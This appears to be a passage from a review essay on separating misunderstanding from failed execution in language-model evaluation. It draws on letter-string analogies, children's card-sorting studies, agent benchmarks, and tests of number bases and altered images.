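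"Human-level" is a loose description, though. With 120 puzzles and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about nine points in each direction. The description also depends on which people are the standard. Hodel and West's students had done well at interval 2, but the participants in the reply did much worse at interval 2 than at interval 1, even though the interval-2 puzzles came from Hodel and West. They averaged 51.5% at interval 2, according to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. One possible reason is that Hodel and West had shown their students an extra example with the shuffled alphabet, while the practice example in the reply used the ordinary alphabet.

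Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require position numbers. They argue that a solver needs to know only what "next" and "previous" mean in the given alphabet, not that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They add that Hofstadter designed the puzzles so that solving them would not involve arithmetic with letter positions.

They also found that code helped less with fixing sequences and sorting, and suggest that turning letters into numbers is less useful for those tasks. That explanation is not very convincing for sorting, because numbers are easy to put in order. The puzzles may instead be ambiguous. In one of their examples, bcfed becomes bcdef, which could mean "sort the letters" or "swap the third and fifth". For vtusw, sorting gives stuvw and swapping gives vtwsu. Running code does not help a model choose between these readings. Whatever the reason, counting alone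 can't explain the remaining errors.

Another objection to the experiment is that GPT-4 made the unfamiliar puzzle familiar by turning letters into numbers, which is the kind of shortcut that Wu and colleagues had worried about. The reply accepts this description but argues that people solve new problems in much the same way, by recasting them as familiar ones, and notes that GPT-4 chose the conversion itself. This is a reasonable defense of the model with code, but it does not show that an inability to count is all that keeps GPT-4 from solving the analogies without code.

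### Could a next-letter question reveal trouble with counting?

At interval 1, a model can name the next letter without counting, by finding r in the list and reading the letter that follows. GPT-4's nearly perfect scores on the check therefore support Lewis and Mitchell's claim that it could find a successor without a position number.

But *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* reports another test, in which GPT-4 had to state the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet. The intervals ranged from −2 to 2. GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time, while choosing at random among those five numbers would give 20%.

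The two results come from different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, but both could be true of the same model. In a successor puzzle where xylk changes to xylw, the model must first recognize that w comes right after k, and then find the letter right after r. The next-letter question tests only the second step, because it states the relation that the model has to infer in the puzzle. A model could therefore answer every next-letter question correctly and still fail the puzzles because it didn't recognize how the letters in the example were related.

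The interval test comes closer to measuring the first half, but it also requires the model to express the relation as a number with the right sign. The model may recognize "next" without being able to say "plus one". A score below random guessing suggests a consistent error, such as reversing the direction or naming numbers outside the range. The 10.8% score therefore doesn't measure counting alone either.

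The next-letter question reveals even less at interval 2. To change tnjr to tnja, the model has to skip q. A model that writes out its reasoning could find the next letter twice, but one that answers at once has to take both steps together. The check that Lewis and Mitchell used suits their simplest puzzles, which have an interval of 1, but it provides little evidence about the wider interval that Hodel and West introduced.

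Researchers could ask which letter comes two places after r. This would reveal difficulty with the longer step, but that is also the puzzle's last step. If a model answered wrongly, researchers again could not tell whether it had failed to understand the new alphabet or failed to carry out the step.

### Children, symbols and a two-step check

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, did ask a two-step question. They gave short letter-string puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Each puzzle appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols that began with an asterisk, an at sign and a percent sign. Their accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

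| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |

All four models did worse in the less familiar alphabets, but neither children nor adults did. Three of the models roughly matched or beat the children in the Latin alphabet, but all of them did much worse than the children with symbols.

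In the comprehension check, the models had to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. They all did worse at two places than at one. This could explain why they struggled with puzzles in which the last letter moves two places. Adults solved 82% of these puzzles, children 52%, Claude 54% and GPT-4o 45%.

It does not explain why puzzles that combined a move to the previous letter with doubled letters were also hard. Claude solved only 20% of these, although the models had little trouble naming the previous letter when asked.

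Claude did about equally well on the check in all three alphabets, so a failure to follow the order of the symbols probably doesn't explain its drop from 68% to 46%. Llama did badly on the symbol version of both the check and the puzzles, so it's unclear whether it could use the new order at all. But each kind of question had only five items, so a single mistake changes a score by 20 percentage points.

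A second check tested one rule at a time, for example by asking what h changes to if c changes to d. Such questions are analogies too, so this check has the same weakness as Hodel and West's. But Stevenson and colleagues also included rules that only repeat letters, which serve as a useful control. The models followed these rules in every alphabet, which shows that they could read the symbols and understood the format. They had trouble only with rules that depended on the order of the alphabet.

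The researchers conclude that the models could not form a working representation of a new alphabet from the list in the prompt. This explanation fits Llama better than Claude, which could answer questions about the alphabet's order directly. Claude seems to have had more trouble combining the order with the rest of the puzzle than with the order itself.

The models and the children were tested under somewhat different conditions. The models had to answer within ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room for a chain of thought, but they got a solved example that the children did not. Some of the models' errors also reflect a different reading of the puzzle. Between 5% and 21% of their answers followed a literal rule such as "replace the last letter with c", and neither the children nor the adults answered this way.

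### Newer models and the limits of counting

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, a November 2026 study, reports results for five recent models on the shuffled alphabet from the earlier dispute, with 600 puzzles at each interval. The strongest model has almost no accuracy gap left to explain.

| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
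| Kimi K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

GPT-5.4 must have understood the new alphabet to score this well, so it does not need a comprehension check. However, the shuffled alphabet may no longer be entirely new to such models, because Hodel and West put it online with their puzzles and later models could have seen it in training. The study used no other alphabet, so it can't rule this out.

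A check would be more useful for GLM-5.3, which lost half its accuracy at interval 2. The prompt gives the same alphabet at both intervals, so overlooking the alphabet is unlikely to explain the additional drop. The model has to infer the wider interval from the example and then apply it, and a next-letter question would not test either step.

The models also still struggle with the kinds of puzzle on which code had helped GPT-4 least. At interval 2, Qwen fixed only 3% of faulty sequences and GLM 7%, while DeepSeek sorted 30% correctly. Some of the answers marked wrong may follow another valid rule, since the 2026 study accepts only one answer per puzzle. People in Lewis and Mitchell's study, for example, sometimes read a "fix" puzzle as an instruction to move a letter by a certain number of places.

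Recent evidence on counting gives the original reply some support, but only for weaker models. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested 126 model variants on counting identical letters in a list without tools. The models typically counted exactly up to some limit and then failed abruptly, often guessing round numbers such as 500. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items, just past the length of the alphabet. Stronger models have far higher limits. In a harder test that required counting records that matched a rule, the best model remained reliable up to 416 matches, so a list of 26 letters should not be too long for it.

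Dai and Fan found that models trained to reason used many more tokens but could count little or no further. By contrast, GPT-5.4 improved from 89.3% on the interval-1 analogies with low reasoning effort to 99.2% with high effort. This improvement might suggest that counting was not the main obstacle in the analogies, but the two tasks involve different kinds of counting. A model can write a number beside each letter of an alphabet and look the numbers up later, whereas with a row of identical letters it has to keep track of how many it has passed.

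A separate counting check might still overstate how well a model counts during an analogy. Dai and Fan had GPT-5.4 mini count between 32 and 96 markers while also answering a different kind of question. Reasoning and coding questions increased its counting errors more than either an equally long piece of irrelevant code or a second counting task. A model may therefore count a list correctly when that is its only task, but miscount when it also has to work out the rule.

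## Can a rule be understood and still not followed?

A comprehension check can separate misunderstanding from failed execution only if it is possible to understand a rule and still not follow it. The clearest human evidence comes from a card-sorting game for young children. An experimenter puts a picture of a blue rabbit on one tray and a picture of a red boat on another, then hands the child cards that show red rabbits and blue boats. Each card matches one picture in color and the other in shape. The child first plays a color game, in which a red rabbit goes with the red boat. After a few cards, the experimenter announces a shape game, in which a red rabbit goes with the blue rabbit.

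Most three-year-olds go on sorting cards by color after the rules change, even though the experimenter repeats the new rules before every card. *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) reviews the experiments. The first study to use the standard version of the task, in 1995, had children sort five cards by each pair of rules. After the switch, 65% of three- and four-year-olds got at least four cards wrong, while 75% of five-year-olds got at least four right. In 89% of cases, a child got all five cards right or all five wrong, which occasional slips would not produce.

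Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) stopped children who were making this mistake and asked them where the boats and the rabbits go in the shape game. Almost all the children pointed to the correct boxes. The experimenter then told them to play the shape game and showed them a rabbit, and nearly all of them sorted it by color again.

This happened even when the children had sorted only one card by the first rule, so a habit formed over many cards is unlikely to be the cause. It also happened when they answered in words. The experimenters labeled the boxes as Ernie's and Big Bird's, after two children's television characters. A child could say that in the shape game rabbits go in Ernie's box and, moments later, say that a red rabbit goes in Big Bird's.

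### A question without conflict

Munakata and Yerys (2001) objected that the question "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" was easier than sorting the cards. The question mentions only shape, but each card also has a color, which matches the other tray. When they asked where the red trucks go in the shape game, children often answered wrongly, just as they often sorted the cards wrongly. With the same conflict in the question as in the task, the gap between children's answers and their sorting largely disappeared.

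According to Rennie, Bull and Diamond, Munakata and Yerys suggested that a child's grasp of a rule can be stronger or weaker. A weak grasp is enough to answer an easy question about trucks, but a child needs a stronger one when the old rule suggests a different answer. If so, children who pass the easy question may still differ in how well they have understood the rule. In support of this, six-year-olds who switched rules in a computer version of the task answered the easy questions faster than those who didn't, although both groups got nearly all of them right.

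In another experiment, Jacques and colleagues (1999) had three- and four-year-olds watch a puppet play the game and judge its sorting. The children said the puppet was right when it kept to the old rule and wrong when it correctly switched to the new one. These judgments closely matched their own sorting. Because the children were only judging the puppet, an inability to stop a practiced hand movement can't explain their errors.

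Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003) argued that children do know the new rule but can't shift their attention from the feature that used to matter. When they had children name the relevant feature of each card before sorting it, 78% of three- and four-year-olds passed. When they left the sorted cards face up, four-year-olds who would normally pass tended to fail. On this account, the question about red trucks is hard for the same reason the sorting is, and a child who answers it wrongly may still know the rule.

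In *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action* (1991), Zelazo and Reznick asked children to sort picture cards into things found inside a house and things found outside. Children of about 32 months could say where a snowman belongs but could not sort the cards reliably, and help with remembering the rules made no difference. A clash between two sets of rules can't explain this result, because there was only one set. However, the question was easier than sorting, because it asked only for the category, while sorting also required the child to connect the category with a box.

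### Matching the conflict in a check

Munakata and Yerys's objection also applies to language models, where the default condition takes the place of the old rule. A question about the position of a list's first item in ThonPy is like the one about trucks, because it contains no code that would suggest the Python answer. The expression `"qrstu"[1]` is harder because it is also valid Python, where it evaluates to r instead of q.

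Most of Wu and colleagues' checks contain some conflict, but the amount can differ from the task's. A ThonPy one-liner usually tests the new indexing once, but a program may look up many positions, and the model has to avoid the familiar answer each time.

If the check posed exactly the same conflict as the task, the two would overlap again. The question about red trucks is the sorting task in words, without the card. If a child gets it wrong, researchers can't tell whether the child no longer knows the new rule or can't resist the old one.

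Researchers would learn more by asking both questions than by asking only one. A model may correctly answer the plain question but not the one where the condition conflicts with the default. It can then state the condition, but it reverts to the default when it has to apply it. If it answers both correctly and still fails the task, the problem is probably in some other step, such as keeping track of a loop.

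### Agents that know the rule and fail

The most direct evidence from recent models comes from *ICLWorld*, in which Liu and colleagues asked agents about a rule before the agents acted on it. In one task, the agent had to tidy three song titles in a music library. One version of the rule required capitals, another required lowercase, and a third required only the last letter to be capitalized.

The researchers compared answers with actions on 54 of their 160 tasks. Each task had three versions of its rule, shown by video, which makes 162 runs per model. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the published percentages correspond to these numbers of runs:

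| | Computer tasks | Robot tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 111 | 51 | 162 |
| Rule question answered correctly | 108 | 50 | 158 |
| Task completed | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Correct answer but failed task | 44–47 | 40–41 | 84–88 |

The last row can be calculated from the others. Astra completed 74 tasks, so at least 84 of the 158 runs with a correct answer failed. At most 88 did, because only 88 runs failed in total. Between 52% and 54% of all runs therefore combined a correct answer with a failure. The two averages give such a narrow range here because Astra answered nearly every question correctly.

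When check scores are lower, averages are much less informative. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 rule questions correctly and completes 20 of the 100 tasks. If all 20 successes follow correct answers, the question probably measures something the task requires, but if they all follow wrong answers, it probably doesn't. The averages are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires pairing the answer and task result from each run.

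Liu and colleagues report both answers and task outcomes for three models: Astra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In 53% to 69% of runs, depending on the model, the model answered correctly but failed the task. At most 6% of runs succeeded after a wrong answer.

That 6% is a share of all runs, not the success rate after a wrong answer. Astra gave only four wrong answers, so its share could not have been above 2.5% even if it had completed the task all four times. To find out whether a wrong answer predicts failure, one would have to compare the success rate in runs with a wrong answer with the rate when agents get no rule.

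In the paired results, misunderstanding may also explain some failures in the two weaker models. DeepSeek failed 84% of its runs and GLM failed 80%. At most 69% of a model's runs failed after a correct answer, so in each model at least one run in ten must have failed after a wrong answer.

### Did the agents break the rule or fail at the work?

An agent can fail a task in *ICLWorld* without breaking the task's rule. In one robot task, Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a certain color order. It identified the order, picked the correct first block and lowered it into the box, but the block did not settle into place. Astra tried several times to grasp it again, then gave up.

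Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which suggests that it usually detected that the result was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task finished in 56% of its own, so it often misjudged what the cameras showed. This is a little like the puppet experiment, where judging a result was also a separate ability from producing it.

On computer tasks, the rule seems to matter more. The clicking and typing should be similar under all three versions of a task, but Astra completed 75.7% of the tasks under one version and 48.6% under each of the other two. It completed 37.8% of the tasks under all three versions.

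Liu and colleagues suggest that whether a model follows a rule depends partly on how well the rule matches what the model would do anyway. In the number puzzle 2048, models did far better when the rule was to maximize the score than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner. This resembles the children's trouble with the new sorting rule. However, some rules may simply be harder to carry out than others.

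Misreading the video probably doesn't explain most of Astra's failures. When Liu and colleagues stated the rule in text instead, Astra completed 67.6% of the computer tasks, compared with 75.7% with the video. If Astra's main difficulty were working out the rule from the video, it should have done better with the written rule.

Partial credit gives a rough idea of where the computer runs went wrong. A failed run earned credit in the longer tasks if the agent completed and saved the step that depended on the rule, and in the easy tasks for each item the agent handled correctly. Only 27% of Astra's failed computer runs in the main experiment earned any credit. In most of the rest, the agent either got the rule-dependent step wrong or never completed it, but the scores don't show which.

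*ICLWorld* also can't show how much harder the altered rules made the tasks, because it has no default condition. In its control, the agent wasn't told the arbitrary rule but still had to satisfy it, which it could do only by luck. A better comparison would use the same tasks with the most natural rule, such as capitalizing the song titles in the ordinary way.

The rule question spares the agent from clicking and gripping, as intended, but it also removes most of the conflict, much as the question about trucks did for the children. The agent only has to recognize a rule it has just watched someone follow, not apply it to new material. Researchers could instead show it a new music library and several possible results, and ask which one follows the rule. The agent would then have to work out what the rule requires, but wouldn't have to operate the application. If Astra again scored about 97%,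 its failures would almost certainly come from carrying out the actions. A much lower score would suggest that it has trouble applying the rule.

### Defining a concept and using it

In *ICLWorld*, the agent learns a new rule from a video. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar gap with concepts that models already know. It uses "Potemkin understanding" for cases in which a model gives answers that would demonstrate understanding in a person, but then misapplies the concept in ways no person would.

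The models defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly about 94% of the time. They made many more mistakes when classifying examples, producing their own or editing existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognized this when asked.

Defining ABAB was easier than filling the gap in the poem. Many textbooks and websites define ABAB, and a model can reproduce the definition without finding a rhyme. To fill the gap, it needs a word that fits both the meaning and the sound of the poem. Asking whether two given words rhyme would be closer to the task, and GPT-4o answered a question of this kind when it judged its own poem. It judged correctly, so its mistake probably came from producing the word, not from misunderstanding rhyme.

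A correct definition is thus weak evidence of understanding, for much the same reason that a rule copied from the prompt is. The model recalls the definition's words from training instead of copying them from the prompt.

### Rules that contradict expectations

A model has no definition to recall for a rule that nobody uses. *Absurd World* tests such rules in a soccer shootout. Albright and colleagues cite Han and colleagues (2025), in whose work models stated rules correctly and then broke them, but in the shootout models only have to say who won.

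Its different sets of rules help to show what kind of strangeness causes trouble. The seven more expensive models without special reasoning training averaged as follows, in percent:

| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 93.7 |
| Teams earn ice cream instead of points | 95.0 |
| Teams shoot a net into a ball | 93.3 |
| The lowest score wins | 91.0 |
| Misses score instead of hits | 84.6 |
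| Misses score, and teams shoot a net into a ball | 83.1 |

The models handled soccer with ice cream as a reward as well as they handled ordinary soccer. The reward is odd, but it doesn't change who wins. They did worst when a missed shot scored, which reverses the usual meaning of each shot. This fits the idea that conflict with a familiar answer is harder to handle than unfamiliar content.

Conflict can't be the whole explanation, though. Letting the lowest score win also reverses the result, but the average fell by less than three points. GPT-4.1 mini showed the opposite pattern, scoring 78% when the lowest score won and 100% under all the other rules. The two reversals also come at different stages, since a model has to remember on each of the ten shots that misses count, but has to remember only once, at the end, that the lowest score wins.

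A good comprehension check for this game would keep the conflict with the usual scoring rule but not require the model to count. If asked whether a miss earns a point, the model could simply copy the rule. Researchers could instead describe one missed shot and ask for the score. If a model got this right every time but still named the wrong winner of a longer match, it would probably be losing track of the rule or the count during the match.

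Some of the wrong answers may be due to chance rather than a bias toward the rules of ordinary soccer. In a further experiment with OpenAI and Google models, Albright and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible outputs. Entropy was often higher for wrong answers than for right ones. They note that this result doesn't establish a bias toward real-world rules, because uncertain models can also be wrong by chance.

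### Explaining addition to a model

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, found that models usually became less accurate at addition when reminded of its rules. If models often understand a rule but fail to follow it, a reminder might be expected to help, or at least do no harm. The tests used ordinary base-10 addition with numbers of up to 20 digits, so there was no altered condition to misunderstand. Three of the prompts gave the principles of addition with solved examples, and another asked the model to explain its approach before calculating. The table shows the paper's measure of accuracy in carrying, in percent.

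| Model | Sum alone | Rules and examples, three prompts | Model explains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.9 | 8.4–16.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 8.8–15.3 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.4 | 9.0–19.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 47.4 | 3.1–6.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 62.9 | 28.4–57.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.5 | 38.3–55.1 | 72.1 |

Yan and colleagues emphasize a drop of 29.49% for Qwen2.5, roughly the difference between its score on the sum alone and its average with the three rule prompts. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and rule prompt raised the score. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns and struggle to apply abstract rules.

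But since every prompt with rules also contained examples, it is unclear which of the two lowered accuracy. Examples can lower accuracy even when the rules are familiar. In *Absurd World*, the more expensive models' average under ordinary scoring fell from 93.7% to 75.3% when the prompt included three solved matches, although those questions were also harder. A prompt with the same addition examples but no rules would have separated the two effects. The models tested on addition were also small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to larger ones.

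Asking models to explain first improved the results of three of the six models and slightly lowered those of two, but Qwen1.5 fell from 47.4% to 7.5%. Researchers could score those explanations as comprehension checks and pair each with the sum that follows. The two tasks would still differ in difficulty, because a model can explain carrying in two sentences but may have to carry correctly many times in a row to complete a 20-digit sum.

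Yan and colleagues also replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, which does alter the condition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. A sample solution from an unnamed model shows how a sum can go wrong even after the model has taken in the new symbols. The problem is dieh + aeir, which stands for 1364 + 2638. The model adds h and r correctly, writing the symbol for 2 and carrying 1. In the next column, it correctly works out that e + i, or 6 + 3, is 9. In the column after that, it adds the same two symbols in the opposite order, i + e, and gets 8.

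## Which other measurements separate misunderstanding from failed execution?

Researchers can use the wrong answers they already have to help separate misunderstanding from failed execution, without asking a second question. For 27+62 in base 9, the correct answer is 100. An answer of 89, the base-10 sum, suggests that the model ignored the base, while 101 suggests a slip in the calculation. Researchers can also change the task, divide it into parts or examine what happens inside the model.

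### Counting default answers

Some of the clearest counts of default answers come from tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) paired 554 edited pictures with ordinary versions. Each edited picture shows an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit, and the default answer is the usual number, in this case two. Twenty-five people judged each picture, and the majority chose the right number for 97.5% of the edited ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. They gave the default answer for 39.1% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors on these pictures were default answers.

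Some of these may be accidents. Each question had four options, so a model that picked one of the three wrong options at random would hit the default a third of the time. Let $d$ be the share of errors that are default answers, $g$ the chance that a slip gives the default by accident, and $r$ the share of errors that come from relying on the default. Then

$$d = r + (1-r)g, \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{d-g}{1-g}.$$

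With $d$ at 77% and $g$ at one-third, $r$ is about two-thirds. The pattern was not caused by the answer options, since 74% of the models' errors were still default answers when they had to write the number themselves.

A model that has understood that a sum is in base 9 can still give the default base-10 answer through a single slip. If it doesn't carry from the right-hand column of 27+62, it writes 9, then 8, and gets 89, which is also the base-10 answer. A better test sum is 58+67, which is 136 in base 9 and 125 in base 10. Using base 10 in just one column gives 135 or 126, so the model has to use it in both to get 125.

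A model may also fall back on the default answer because it can't do the task. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models on altered animals, logos, flags and other familiar images. The models gave the default answer 75.7% of the time and the right answer 17.1% of the time. With the backgrounds removed, default answers fell to 35.1%, but right answers rose only to 38.1%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so on balance only about half of the lost default answers became right ones. Unless removing the backgrounds made the parts harder to count, the models would have miscounted many of these pictures even without the influence of the usual number.

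The models also used the pictures to some extent. Alzahrani and colleagues found that they gave the default answer 64–67% of the time when a part was missing but 22–36% of the time when there were extra parts. A model that answered from memory alone would give the default equally often in both cases.

Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were altered and to count only what they saw. This warning raised accuracy on the edited pictures by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Not expecting an unusual picture can therefore explain only a small part of the gap, unless the models overlooked the warning too.

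### Asking for a program

If a model writes a program for base-9 addition and a computer runs it, the model can show that it understands the base without doing the arithmetic itself. In Python, for example, `int("27", 9)` reads 27 as a base-9 number and returns 25. A model that ignored the base would write a program that adds 27 and 62 as decimal numbers and returns 89.

Suppose a model gets 40% of base-9 sums right without code, but a program it writes gets all of them right. The model must have understood what the base requires, at least when it wrote the program. Similarly, in the dispute over letter strings, GPT-4 did about as well as people in the shuffled alphabet once it could run code.

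Errors in a program are easier to interpret than errors in a single sum, because the program repeats the same mistake in every sum of the same kind. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, wrote out a procedure that a model might follow to add two-digit numbers in base 8. It adds them in base 10 and then corrects the digits. If the right-hand digits add up to ten or more, it adds 2 to the last digit. This gives the right answer for 25+16, where 41 becomes 43, but for 25+56 it gives 83 instead of 103.

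Ye and colleagues intended the procedure only for two-digit answers. If a model offered it as a general method, this sum would show that the model could correct the last digit but had not accounted for the carry out of the next column.

Writing a program requires coding skill, so a faulty program doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the base. A correct program may come from memory, because converting between number bases is a common programming exercise. ThonPy would be a better test because the model is less likely to have memorized a solution. Researchers could ask for a program that translates ThonPy into ordinary Python, turning `"qrstu"[4]` into `"qrstu"[3]`, and compare the results. This still wouldn't show whether the model had the indexing rule in mind when it worked through a program by hand.

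### A ladder of checks

A single check measures understanding at only one level of difficulty. Researchers could ask the model to restate the condition, then carry out a single step of the task, then complete the full task. They would also ask every question under the default condition and compare how quickly the two sets of scores fall as the questions get harder.

The figures in this example are invented. Two models do equally well in base 10, and every column in the base-9 sums requires the new base. All scores are percentages.

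| Question | Base 10, both models | Base 9, model A | Base 9, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the highest digit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add two digits, such as 7+5 | 99 | 59 | 89 |
| Add two-digit numbers | 98 | 59 | 79 |
| Add four-digit numbers | 96 | 58 | 63 |

Dividing each base-9 score by the base-10 score beside it removes the errors that the models would make in any base. For model A, the result is about 60% in all three rows that involve addition. The model loses accuracy as soon as it has to use base 9, but longer sums don't increase this loss. This is what one would expect from a model that uses base 9 in 60% of its replies and then adds normally.

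Model B scores about 90%, 81% and 66%, close to 0.9, 0.9² and 0.9⁴. It seems to use base 9 every time but get one column in ten wrong. Two-digit sums alone would show only that model B was better.

The ladder can't break down the first step that uses the base, such as adding 7 and 5, so the check and the task still overlap at that step. Model A may also have understood the base every time but chosen a faulty method in 40% of its replies. Real scores may fit neither pattern, as GPT-4's did on longer sums.

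Vo and colleagues asked models to count and to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" On the original pictures, every model answered both kinds of question perfectly. On the altered pictures, average accuracy was 25.1% for the yes-or-no questions and 17.1% for counting. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions, so the models were clearly biased toward the default answer.

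The easier question is an imperfect test because it mentions the usual number. Alzahrani and colleagues left out such questions because vision-language models tend to answer yes to them. The model also still has to notice how many legs the animal has. Asking whether the same animal has five legs would help separate a habit of saying yes from a belief that it has four.

The default version of a task is a useful comparison only if it requires the same work as the altered one. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when there were two parts to 20% when there were seven or more, while accuracy on ordinary pictures showed no such decline. The unusual number may not explain the whole difference, because a model can answer questions about ordinary pictures from memory, without counting. To measure how well it counts, researchers would need objects with no usual number, such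 as coins on a table.

### Alterations that need little computation

Another approach is to choose an altered condition that is easy to apply. In *Redefine*, one of the tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a model must redefine π as 462 and choose 4 or 3 as its first digit. Finding the first digit requires no arithmetic, so a model that answers 3 probably hasn't failed at a calculation.

All the model families in that test did better than chance at their smallest size, but more than half were at or below chance at their largest. The task's designer had expected larger models to have more trouble setting aside familiar meanings. Because there are only two options, every wrong answer is a default answer, so counting default answers adds no information beyond accuracy. A score near 50% may also come from guessing.

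In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used invented languages to test the claim that models only reproduce superficial patterns from their training text. They described the rules in words, without sample outputs, and avoided rules that depended on counting or mathematics.

One experiment tested whether models were merely copying from the prompt. The researchers used three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same thing but also contained a list of rare letter pairs. The third described those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models were merely copying, the list should have had a similar effect in the second and third prompts. The table shows the median percentage of a story's letter pairs that were on the list, after the researchers removed text that was not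 part of the story.

| Model | English story, no list | English story, with list | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

The models used the pairs heavily only when the instructions called for them. A comprehension check could include the same control by mentioning base 9 in a prompt that asks for a sum in base 10. A model that answered in base 9 would be reacting to the mention of base 9 without understanding its role in the prompt.

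Llama, the fifth system tested, used almost none of the pairs under any instruction. Its results with the list did not differ reliably between the two kinds of story. It was the only model not trained to follow instructions, so it may not have treated the description as a request. The task required little computation, which rules out arithmetic as the cause but doesn't show whether Llama misunderstood the rule or could not produce such unusual text.

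Another rule added an irrelevant second verb, marked with the ending "-qw". In the version where this verb also had to be unrelated in meaning to the first, all the models chose less similar verbs. Zimmerman and colleagues counted a change in the expected direction as evidence of following the rule, even if the output was far from perfect. That standard suits their question of whether models respond to meaning at all, but it can't show how much of an accuracy gap comes from misunderstanding.

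The translation rules were harder because the models had to combine new words, endings and word orders. Some models still produced exact translations, even when the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, and they could hardly have done so without understanding the rules. But a model that failed may have understood each rule and made a mistake in combining them, since a task without arithmetic can still include steps that a model gets wrong.

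### Scoring the stages separately

Researchers can also leave the task unchanged and score each stage separately. *ICLWorld* did this with two stages, pairing questions about a rule with the actions that followed. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* uses four stages, in which a model must identify the relevant quantities, work out how they depend on each other, identify what has changed, and determine the result. At each stage, the model receives the correct answers to the earlier ones, so an early mistake can't lower a later score.

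The study includes the number-base problems from Wu and colleagues. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model leaves out correct items or adds wrong ones.

| Model | Identify the number base | Work out the intermediate quantity | Give the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.6 | 76.3 | 70.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.3 | 59.1 | 52.4 |
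| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.9 | 72.1 | 65.4 |

The two Llama models identified the base about equally well, but Scout scored 18 points lower on the final result. Both had received the correct earlier answers, so the difference must come from the later work. However, a model told that the base is 8 may still not know how base 8 works, so misunderstanding could cause some of the later errors.

Another experiment improved individual stages and measured the change in the final score. On a code-writing task, specialized tools raised Scout's score for identifying the changed quantity by 17 points, but the final score rose by only 2.7. Prompts that helped it reason about quantities not stated in the problem raised the final score by 11.2 points. Help with this reasoning had a larger effect than help with identification in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. None of the datasets covered number bases,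 so these results don't settle where models fail in base 9.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) separated the stages by hiding a value and then revealing it. One of its programs takes a number x and uses a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x+r when r is below 5 and x×r otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r−x.

Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20. Then r must be 3, and the program would have returned −7 if x had been 10. In the easier version, the question gives r as 3, so the model only has to run the program with the new x. If the model succeeds there but fails when r is hidden, it probably has trouble working out r.

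Most models without special reasoning training scored below 10% on hidden-value programs with a certain kind of loop, but above 70% when given the value. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the revealed versions almost perfectly, but with three hidden values it gave exactly the right set of answers only 42% of the time. The comparison is not quite even, because there is only one answer when the value is given, while several hidden values can fit the same observation and the model then has to list every possible answer.

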